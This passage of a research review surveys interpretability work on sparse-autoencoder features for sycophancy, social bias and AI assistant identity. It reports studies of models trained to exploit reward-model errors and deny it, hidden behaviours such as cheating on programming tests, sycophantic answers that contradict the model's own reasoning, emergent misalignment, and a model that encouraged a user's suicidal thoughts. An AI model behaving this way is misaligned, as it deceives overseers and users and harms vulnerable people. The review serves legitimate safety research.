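| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

Writing out their reasoning usually made models less sycophantic, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. The reasoning could also disguise sycophancy. On one algebra problem, Qwen calculated 2 but chose 12.5, the option the user had suggested.

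Feng and colleagues then tracked dictionary features during the reasoning of the three open models. They searched Neuronpedia, an online database of features, for the word "sycophantic" and report taking the 50 best matches for each model. Their published lists are shorter, with 33 features for Llama, 29 for Qwen (not counting three repeats) and 20 for Gemma. For each model, they compared 50 cases in which reasoning had corrected a sycophantic choice with 50 in which the final answer was sycophantic. In the corrected cases, feature activity peaked early, dropped sharply in the first half of the reasoning and stayed low. In the sycophantic cases, it dropped less or rose.

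Most of these features have little to do with sycophancy. Qwen's list includes "people pleasing" and "insincerity or flattery", but also "fierce" and "power struggles". Llama's includes "presidential" and "tragic". Gemma's includes references to a team's fans, and none of its descriptions mentions flattery or agreement. Even a fitting description would be weak evidence of what a feature does, since some deception features stayed inactive during lies.

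The study also lacks a comparison with random features from the same layers. A model that corrects itself may simply stop discussing the user's suggestion and do the calculation, and many features related to people and opinions would then become less active. Feng and colleagues scaled each feature separately, so a barely active feature counts as much as a strongly active one.

Feng and colleagues' main evidence for a shift during reasoning comes from another method, the tuned lens, which translates a layer's activations into predictions of the next word. The feature results agree with it, but they picked the layers partly because the tuned lens had shown clear shifts there. They describe the feature analysis as illustrative, not independent evidence. Features found by keyword search still need to be tested to establish that they track sycophancy.

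*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses a stricter filter, in which a language model classifies each feature as related to sycophancy or not, based on the feature's description and top tokens. This would probably remove "presidential", but it still depends on how well the description and tokens represent the feature.

### Features for being addressed

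Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, looked for a cause of sycophancy instead of a feature for sycophancy itself. They hypothesised that chat training teaches a model to address somebody and satisfy that person, and that merely recognising an addressee therefore encourages sycophancy. They built contrastive pairs in which only one member contained a cue to being addressed, such as an instruction to reply to a user instead of continuing a text. For each cue, they chose the feature that became most active when the cue was present and the one that became most active when it was absent.

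They then steered the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with these features. The instruction cue had the strongest effects. In the table, "flips" is the share of correct answers that the model changed after the user objected. "Validation" is a score for how much the model endorsed the feelings and views of people whom online forum readers had judged to be in the wrong.

| Chat model and measure | Steered with the "not addressed" feature | No steering | Steered with the "addressed" feature |
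|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, flips | 74% | 75% | 85% |
| Gemma, validation | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Llama, flips | 67% | 72% | 75% |
| Llama, validation | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Across all cues and measures, 58 of 60 comparisons for the Gemma chat model and 54 of 60 for Llama were statistically significant in the expected direction. Ten of the Llama comparisons are duplicates, because the same feature ranked first for two cues. Random features at the same strength had no such effect.

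In the base models, only 4 of 64 comparisons were significant in the expected direction. But the "not addressed" feature cut the flip rate in base Llama from 48% to 29%, a bigger drop than in either chat model. The connection between being addressed and giving in on factual questions may therefore not come entirely from chat training.

Sun and colleagues also trained base Gemma models to converse with a user labelled "John". The models were about as sycophantic towards people with other names, so the behaviour was not specific to John. The experiment also suggests that validation and giving way on facts can develop separately. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the first stage of training raised the validation score from 0.04 to 0.45, while the flip rate barely changed, from 58% to 59%. Both measures rose in the 2-billion-parameter model.

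### Features compared with ordinary probes

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (*A Few Bad Neurons*, 2026) trained probes on dictionary features and on ordinary activations to detect sycophancy in Gemma 2 models, but their paper reports conflicting results. In one place, the feature probe is 93% to 100% accurate and the ordinary probe 100%. In another, the feature probe is about 80% accurate and the ordinary probe about 60%.

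The test may also have been too easy. The sycophantic examples came from prompts that pressured the model, for instance by claiming that an expert panel had unanimously agreed on an answer, while the other examples came from plain questions. A probe could tell them apart by detecting pressure in the prompt rather than sycophancy in the response.

O'Brien and colleagues next used each probe to select neurons, about 3% of the total in the feature version, and fine-tuned only those neurons to make the model less sycophantic. They measured how often the model preferred a sycophantic answer to a neutral one:

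| Model and topic | Before | Guided by features | Guided by ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, language research | 91% | 50% | 50% |
| 2B, philosophy | 90% | 50% | 54% |
| 2B, politics | 50% | 80% | 86% |
| 9B, language research | 99% | 83% | 80% |
| 9B, philosophy | 99% | 61% | 70% |
| 9B, politics | 74% | 86% | 92% |

Features gave slightly better results on most rows. But both methods made the models more sycophantic about politics, although the paper lists politics among the improvements. The scores of 50% are also ambiguous, since a model choosing at random would score the same. On a broader set of sycophancy tests, the ordinary probe gave better results than the feature probe on several measures for the larger model.

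A dictionary may not be necessary for detecting or steering sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) probes individual layers and attention heads for a model's switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one, then steers the model with the resulting directions.

### The audit of a model with a hidden aim

A model can also learn to satisfy its grader instead of its user. In one common form of training, a reward model that imitates human raters scores the language model's answers, and the language model can learn to exploit any systematic errors in the reward model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit fictional reward-model errors and to deny doing so, then asked four teams to discover its aim. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

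That count doesn't show how much dictionary features contributed. An open replication using Llama 3.3 70B gives more direct evidence. Anthropic reports that simple methods without access to the model's internals failed to uncover the aim. In a similar baseline in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the replica never admitted to exploiting the reward model's errors. But a feature related to reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses reward models, was active when the replica exploited them. The dictionary came from the original Llama model, so it had not learned this feature from the replica.

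An auditor who looked only for flattery would probably miss this feature. But activity related to reinforcement learning would be strange in an answer about a recipe, for example, and might prompt an auditor to investigate. Anthropic did not run an audit with the replica, so it does not know whether the feature would have helped a team find the aim.

Human audits are also hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't take part again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that uncovered hidden goals in tests and now help audit models such as Claude 4. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator to compare auditing tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the target model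 to continue. Dictionary features provided little benefit on any type of model.

Features helped in one case, raising detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. But with each of three other tools, the bias was detected in 14 or 15 runs, and two of those tools had no access to the model's internals. In another case, the investigator found relevant features, which pointed towards competitive programming, but did not work out from them that the model was cheating on programming tests.

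The benchmark treats flattery and deference to users as separate behaviours. The investigator reliably found flattery through ordinary chat because it appeared in everyday answers. It found deference in only 17 of 64 runs, though summaries of longer test conversations raised this to 41. A feature for deference would therefore be more useful to an auditor than one for flattery. The dictionary tool was poorly suited to finding a deference feature because it always used the same 50 general prompts, and a model can't defer to a mistaken user if the prompt contains no mistake.

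### Praise is covered better than deference

The known features cover effusive praise best. The features for being addressed also affect how much a model validates the user and, to a lesser extent, how willing it is to abandon a correct answer, but they can't be used to detect when it is doing either. Claude 3 Sonnet also has an agreement feature, and steering with it worked, but agreement isn't always sycophantic, because the user may be right.

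A feature for deferring to users on facts would have to depend on both the user's claim and the answer the model would have given without it. Researchers could look for one by asking the same questions with a correct claim, a wrong claim and no claim from the user. The feature should fire when the model accepts a wrong claim that contradicts the answer it gave without any claim, but not when it accepts a correct claim or politely rejects a wrong one. The comparison should include replies with and without praise, to rule out features that only track flattery.

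## Features for gender, race and other social bias

The term "bias feature" has at least four meanings. Templeton and colleagues found many features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to racism, sexism, hatred and slurs, and later studies found features for people's social groups in other models.

| What the feature fires on | Example |
|---|---|
| Slurs and hatred | 34M/3336924, racist slurs |
| Talk about discrimination | 34M/24442848, gender gaps in professions |
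| A stereotyped association | 34M/13259199, traits seen as inherently masculine or feminine |
| A person's group | a feature for Black patients in Gemma 2 |

A feature for slurs could help to filter abusive text, but a model can treat applicants unfairly without using a slur. A feature for talk about discrimination may fire on unbiased text, such as a news report about unequal pay. A feature for a person's group, such as their gender or race, contributes to bias when the model uses it in a decision for which the group should be irrelevant. The feature isn't a bias in itself, since a model often has to recognise who a text is about.

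A short description often leaves unclear whether a feature fires on text that expresses a bias, text that objects to it, or both. For example, feature 34M/30611751 is described as being about references to Muslims and Islam being associated with terrorism, which could cover either kind of text or both.

### The nurse sentence

Templeton and colleagues call 34M/24442848 the gender bias awareness feature. It fires, for example, on a statement that female nurses in the US outnumber male nurses by about ten to one. It also fires where a writer explains that they might call a dental hygienist "she" because over 90% of hygienists are women.

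The researchers asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered five completions, three with "she" and two with "he". With the feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, it answered that people typically complete the sentence with a feminine pronoun, and its examples used only "she" and "her". It added that nursing has historically been female-dominated, that there are many male nurses, and that the choice of pronoun shows the influence of gender stereotypes.

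*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) includes a second unsteered answer that also mixes "he" and "she", so the change is probably not due to chance. The steered model followed the stereotype and commented on it in the same answer, much as the writer on dental hygienists did. The name "awareness" is therefore misleading if it suggests that turning the feature up makes the model fairer.

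### Forcing the model to be hateful

When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They found this unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested some kind of internal conflict. In a similar later result, strongly amplifying an unsafe code feature made Claude Mythos Preview refuse to continue.

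Templeton and colleagues warn that the experiment doesn't mean the model would write racist text in normal use, because clamping forces it to do something its training taught it to resist strongly. They also note that weaker activations of such features can correspond to subtler discrimination. This complicates using the features for monitoring. A high threshold would catch open abuse but miss subtle cases, while a low one would include weak activations that are often only loosely related to a feature's name.

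### Twenty-nine features on a bias benchmark

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, the model's scores on the general-knowledge benchmarks MMLU and PubMedQA stayed reasonably stable at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

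They measured bias with BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its multilingual version. A grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. Without further information, the correct answer is that you can't tell, and the stereotyped answer is "the grandfather".

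For political views, the researchers counted how often the model chose anti-abortion or anti-immigration answers. The table gives some of the changes:

| Feature turned up | Expected effect | Less expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness, −5 to 5 | gender bias up 10% | age bias up 13% |
| Multiple perspectives, 0 to 5 | overall bias down about 3% | age bias down 17% |
| Anti-abortion stance, −5 to 5 | anti-abortion answers up 50% | anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
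| Immigration, −5 to 5 | anti-immigration answers up 3.9% | not reported |

The gender feature affected age bias more than gender bias, although it doesn't necessarily fire on text about age. The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than the immigration feature did. Anthropic concludes that a feature's label is not always a reliable guide to its effects.

All 29 features concerned bias or politics, so the experiment doesn't show how much an unrelated feature would have changed the scores. The scores were also noisy because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples.

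Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias on all nine dimensions. They may do this just by making the model more willing to answer that it can't tell. That answer is correct when the text is ambiguous but wrong when the text settles the question, which might be why the neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ. In a preliminary comparison on the political questions, changing the prompt was about as sensitive and specific as steering.

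### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Researchers can also switch off features that a model shouldn't be using. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method for this, SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender.

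SHIFT first finds the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on this biased data. A person then reads the top-activating examples for each feature, along with the words it promotes, and judges whether it is relevant to the task. Of the 67 features found, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and set them to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

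| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender would be expected to agree with it 50% of the time. SHIFT with further training thus came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. People could not make the same judgements about single neurons, which were too hard to interpret.

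The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the test was too easy. Ten of the 55 features came from the dictionary for the token embeddings, so they depended only on individual words. Removing only these ten gave an accuracy of 85.6% on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed. The post also describes a simpler solution, which is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies. A classifier trained on the edited text, using an earlier layer, reached 93.7% and 89.2%.

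Deleting gendered words requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem, whereas a person using SHIFT can discover this by reading the features. But the experiment doesn't show that SHIFT would work when the unwanted information is in the meaning of a whole passage rather than in words like "she".

### A feature for Black patients

Medical notes are a harder case because they often contain hints about a patient's race without stating it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied discharge summaries of patients who had reported their race as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The researchers trained a probe to predict race from the dictionary features of two Gemma 2 models, and selected the most predictive feature in each.

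In both models, this was a feature for references to African Americans. By itself, it ranked a random Black patient above a random white patient 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one. Besides the words "Black" and "African American", it fired on conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure during pregnancy). It also fired on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police.

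The published labels were often little help with medical notes. One feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs fired on heart valve replacements, and one labelled as highway development fired on blood vessels and the word "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new descriptions based on such notes.

They then added the Black patient feature's direction while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays, and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Steering with a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models had to state the patient's race at the start of the answer, and after steering with the Black patient feature they usually wrote that the patient was Black. But none of their explanations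 mentioned race as a reason, so a doctor reading them would not have noticed the influence of race.

These increases probably overstate the effect of race alone. The feature also activates on violence and arrests, so adding its direction may have changed the model's answers through violence as well as race. The researchers chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced on a separate set of notes. The experiment is better evidence that the model links these concepts than of how it answers questions about a typical Black patient.

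### Why ablation helped only on the simple task

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by ablating the feature. In a simple task, the models invented a patient with a given condition. The table shows how many of these patients were Black:

| Condition | No change | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
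| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than the prompt on all three conditions. The right share of Black patients isn't zero, though, since two of these conditions are more common among them.

For more realistic tasks, the researchers wrote either "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical case descriptions and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions or should receive pain medication. Across five combinations of task and model, stating that the patient was Black changed the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" by 0.15 to 0.51, in either direction. If a model were otherwise undecided, a change of 0.15 towards "yes" would raise the probability of that answer from 50% to 54%, and a change of 0.51 would raise it to 62%. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white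 patients.

The researchers ablated every race-related feature they could identify, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The racial difference didn't change in three of the five cases, but it fell by 0.05 for fibroids (about a tenth of the original difference) and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension (about a sixth). Ablating race features in five layers at once didn't help either. A prompt telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four cases but overcorrected in the fifth.

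Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few features when the model invents a patient, but spread out and mixed with medical concepts when it reasons about a detailed case.

### Other groups and languages

Tumurchuluun and colleagues looked for features linked to stereotypes about age, disability, gender identity, appearance, class and sexual orientation, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. When asked whether a grandfather or his grandson was struggling with a phone, Llama 3.1 8B chose the grandfather in every language except Turkish. In Dutch, it chose the grandfather even when the text stated that the grandson was struggling.

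To find features, the researchers compared activations on the stereotyped answer with those on the alternative. Of 139 selected Llama features with published descriptions, 123 matched the category the researchers had chosen them for. This is limited evidence that the features represent stereotypes, because the two answers also name different people. A feature that fires on "grandfather" but not on "grandson" may represent old age, with no link to the stereotype that old people are uncomfortable with technology.

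The researchers then ablated individual features and measured bias on a separate benchmark in English, Spanish and Dutch. Some ablations reduced bias and others increased it. Depending on the dictionary, 6% to 18% of the features had effects consistent enough across languages to count as language-agnostic, and none had consistent effects across the social categories. An ablation that reduces age bias in English may therefore fail to reduce it in Dutch or to reduce disability bias.

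The percentages come from four very different dictionaries. One had about 50 features active on a typical token, while the two multilingual ones had about 10,800 and 26,900. A dictionary with that many active features is hardly sparse, and one might expect removing a single feature to have little effect.

### Hiring and lending

Unbiased decisions in a simple test are weak evidence that a model ignores race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen job applicants. With short prompts that warned against discrimination, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over white applicants and women over men.

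Chat training may contribute to this. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) had models make 70,800 choices between pairs of candidates across 177 occupations. The estimated effect of being female was more than four times as large in the instruction-tuned model (0.119) as in the base model (0.026). Someone who looked only for features that disadvantage women could miss a bias in their favor.

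Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found that a model whose decisions seemed fair still represented race clearly. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or white people. Approval rates were about the same, but the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through the layers, and adding multiples of this difference at sensitive layers reversed nearly all decisions. In Gemma, pushing applications with white-associated names towards the Black average had a strong effect, while pushing those with Black-associated names towards the white average had a much weaker one. Qwen2.5 showed the opposite asymmetry.

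Tripathy and Buckmann added 5 to 40 times the average difference. Approval rates were equal when the difference was its ordinary size, so the result shows a vulnerability more than discrimination in normal use. The vulnerability could still matter, because another language model wrote prompts that biased Gemma against applicants with Black-associated names without openly asking for bias. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to search for the source of the racial difference, but could not trace it to specific features.

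### Why removing a group feature need not remove the bias

A model may spread information about a person's group over many features, only some of which researchers recognise. If information about race were spread evenly over 50 features and researchers ablated seven, 86% of it would remain. Some of the remaining features may not look like race features. A feature for Morehouse College, where most students are Black, would have a label that doesn't mention race, but in the hiring study, models became biased when an anonymous résumé mentioned the college.

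Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, found such indirect routes in Gemma 2 9B. They asked the model to assign a race or gender to names, which tests recognition, and to professions, which tests stereotypes. Many of the features with the most influence on its answers fired on formal or technical language instead of on social groups. The researchers measured stereotyping as the distance between the model's answers and an even split between groups, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

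$$KL(P\|R) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

P(c) is the share of answers that name group c, and R(c) is the share in an even split.

Ablating the features that most influenced how the model assigned race to names reduced racial stereotyping of professions by 34.2%, while accuracy on names fell by only 2.1%. The equivalent ablation for gender had a small effect, reducing stereotyping by 6.1%. If the model classified 80% of nurses as female, a 6.1% reduction in the divergence used to measure stereotyping would lower that to about 79%.

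Other choices of features backfired. Ablating only the features that were both influential and correlated with race could increase racial stereotyping by more than 95%. Even the successful ablation for race made the answers less skewed for engineers but more skewed for some other jobs, including janitor and carpenter. Ablating influential features for the education a profession requires made the model answer "Bachelor's degree" too often and increased its distance from real employment statistics by 75.5%.

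One way round the problem of scattered features is to edit a whole direction without using a dictionary. Karvonen and Marks built a mean-difference direction between two groups from labelled examples, adjusting for how much each number normally varies. They then moved every activation vector **v** to the midpoint b between the two groups along this direction **u**, which has length 1:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

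If the two groups average 2 and 4 along **u**, every vector gets the value 3. This reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%, even when the only clue to race was a college. MMLU scores fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models.

Editing with a labelled direction worked in the hiring task, which suggests that the weak results on medical notes may be partly due to the dictionary, since a labelled direction can include information that the dictionary splits among many features. But the tasks also differ, and applying the same edit to the medical notes would show whether the direction is better or the task is harder.

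Even a method that removed all information about race could do harm, because the information is sometimes relevant. Ahsan and Wallace don't want a model's predictions to be the same for every group, since this could make it ignore medical facts associated with race. A translator likewise has to recognise names from minority groups. If a feature for a medical condition also carries information about race, ablating it may remove something a doctor needs, but keeping it may preserve the bias. Shan and Mueller therefore define the goal separately for each task. They want a feature to have no effect where it is irrelevant and keep its effect where it is relevant, which switching it off for every input can't achieve.

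## Features for the model's identity as an AI assistant

A chat model normally answers as a character, a helpful AI named by its developer. Templeton and colleagues looked for features related to this character by asking Claude 3 Sonnet about itself. Later studies found features that strengthen or weaken when training changes the character, and one of these studies used features to change how often a model claims to be conscious.

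### Robots, ghosts and service work

Templeton and colleagues used four questions: "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" They collected the features that fired most strongly across all four and filtered out those that also fired on a question about today's weather. They list twelve features, all from the smallest dictionary:

| Feature | What it responds to |
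|---|---|
| 1M/620196 | answering "I'm fine" or something similarly positive but insincere |
| 1M/885402 | ghosts, souls and angels |
| 1M/1040281 | robots and AIs referred to as "he" or "she" |
| 1M/566660 | androids, cyborgs and other artificial beings |
| 1M/504281 | AI that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity |
| 1M/109078 | being trapped or confined, for example in a bottle |
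| 1M/194792 | statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency |
| 1M/626060 | "I", "me" and other first-person words |
| 1M/17167 | quotation marks and reported speech |
| 1M/468028 | negation and absence |
| 1M/383983 | employees doing a service job |
| 1M/579238 | characters who realise that they are fictional |

Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of its assistant character draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. They warn that an active feature for dangerous AI doesn't imply malicious goals, and that active features for consciousness don't imply that the model is conscious. The model might use emotion features to state that it has no emotions, or the dangerous AI feature to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless. Other entries also have ordinary explanations. "I'm fine" is the standard reply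 to "How are you doing?", and denying feelings requires a way to represent negation.

The weather question rules out features that respond to any short question in a chat, but not features that respond to questions about anyone's inner life. A stricter control would be "What is it like to be a nurse?" If the features for souls and entrapment also fired on that question, they would have little to do with the model's identity.

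### Learning about assistants from other text

The dictionary's training data contained no conversations in the human-assistant format, so the dictionary must have learned these features from other text, such as fiction and forum posts. One feature that fires on many chats with Claude also fires on text in which people ask Amazon's Alexa whether it is happy. Claude therefore represents its conversations partly with concepts that also apply to other chatbots.

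The missing chats also limit what the experiment can show. If chat training gave the model a new direction specific to Claude, this dictionary would probably have missed it or split it into more familiar concepts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) raises a similar concern about interpretability research in general. Representations that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

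Feature 1M/80091 activates especially reliably on the human-assistant format. In ordinary text, it activates on assistants and on speakers in dialogues, such as a talk-show host, a secretary or a character in a video game. The unmodified model answers that it is an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic when asked who it is. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to −2 times its maximum activation, the model answered, "I am a person who is here to help you."

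The steered model gave up its identity as an AI but still offered to help, so the feature doesn't control the whole assistant character. Templeton and colleagues only speculate that the feature plays an important part in representing the assistant. Their evidence is a single exchange, and ablation would be a better test of whether the model normally relies on the feature to identify as an AI.

### The toxic persona feature

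Training a model to misbehave in one narrow area can make it misbehave in unrelated areas too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features responsible. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and programming, usually with 6,000 examples. They also trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, using pretraining text. They then searched it in four steps:

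1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after the model's training on bad answers.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activation had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, while limiting incoherent answers to 10%.
4. They named these ten features from their top-activating examples.

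Feature #10, numbered by its rank in the second step, controlled misalignment most strongly. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. It fires on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safety training) that tell the model to adopt a persona. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, in the style of a comically evil character, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

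These features suggest how narrow training could have such broad effects. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Strengthening one of these personas makes bad car advice more likely, which the new training rewards. But it also makes the persona's other behaviors more likely, such as recommending crimes.

The increase in feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but Wang and colleagues had used many of the same models to find the feature, which weakens this evidence. More usefully, when they trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers, the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature could therefore provide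 an early warning, at least for this kind of problem.

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by training it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, but further training on health advice left the model more likely to write insecure code than further training on secure code did. Training in another area thus seems to suppress broad misalignment more than it suppresses the specific behaviour the model was first trained on.

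Wang and colleagues concede that this was a relatively easy case because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that produced it. When they compared activations on the training examples instead of the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activations increased most. But it is unclear how researchers would identify which of the 100 mattered without a known behaviour to measure.

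### Restoring the assistant

Training on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell the most. The one that fell most, #−1, is most active on the marker that opens an assistant's reply. In web documents, it fires on instructional and explanatory text. Steering towards it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

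OpenAI calls this the assistant persona feature. It might instead represent a tone, since steering towards it produced clear, practical advice and steering away from it produced whimsical answers. A model that has a neutral, practical tone will seldom recommend a bank robbery, whatever character it adopts. The feature's strong response to the marker is better evidence that it is linked to the assistant's role.

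Many of the features that could restore good behaviour caused little misalignment when OpenAI turned them down in the original model. Weakening the assistant character therefore doesn't necessarily produce a malicious one. This fits the result for feature 1M/80091 in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the steered model claimed to be a person but remained polite.

The features that change most during training may not be the ones that most influence behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used attribution to compare a single model's good and bad answers to the same prompts. The top feature, which they call "provocative", activates on heated political argument. It steered a model towards misalignment more strongly than any of the 100 features that changed most during training. It was also the top feature in a separate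 study of a model that validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. A general tendency towards extreme statements may therefore contribute to emergent misalignment alongside villainous personas.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports the broader account with evidence from open models. It uses dictionaries to compare four models before and after harmful training. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features for safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering with single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of the influential features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

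*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether the persona precedes misalignment, without using dictionary features. It extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then compares their effects with those of random directions. This is stronger evidence that the persona comes first than finding it in a model that is already misaligned.

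### Playing a part without ceasing to be the assistant

A user can also change the character by asking the model to play a role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries for three layers of Gemma 3 4B to study what happens to the assistant's features when it does. The model replied to emotional messages either as itself or as one of four characters: a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog. In a third condition, it wrote stories about emotional characters. After filtering and steering, the researchers identified 15 features that bring out the assistant's identity or habits.

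Many of these features remained active during role-play. One that makes the model describe itself as an AI fired in 47% to 99% of replies, depending on the character. Another, in a later layer, represents Gemma as a language model from Google. It fired in 11% to 68% of replies but in at most about 2% of stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-play adds a persona to the assistant, whereas characters in a story don't have the assistant at their core.

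Part of the difference may come from the prompts. A feature for comforting the user fired in at least 99.5% of replies from the assistant and from all four characters. In those conditions the user had expressed an emotion, while in the story condition the user had only requested a story, so the feature might respond to the user's emotion rather than to who is speaking. This explanation works less well for the Gemma identity feature, which has no obvious connection with emotion.

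Danilov and colleagues also found two features that seem to separate speaking as a character from commenting as an assistant. One, feature 133, fired in 4.3% of ordinary assistant conversations but 23% of those where the user expressed stress. In such cases the assistant sometimes became theatrical and added stage directions. Steering away from the feature restored its usual manner.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *The Assistant Axis*, using a direction built without a dictionary. They had three larger open models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over the fully played roles from the average for the models' default behaviour. Consultants and reviewers fall near the assistant end of the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, while ghosts and bards fall towards the other end. Steering away from the assistant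 end made models more likely to identify as something else, and strong steering often made them sound mystical.

Models also drifted along this axis without steering, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on how they work. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the axis mitigated this. Such drift might also help explain why questions about Claude's inner life activated a feature for ghosts and souls, although nobody has shown a connection.

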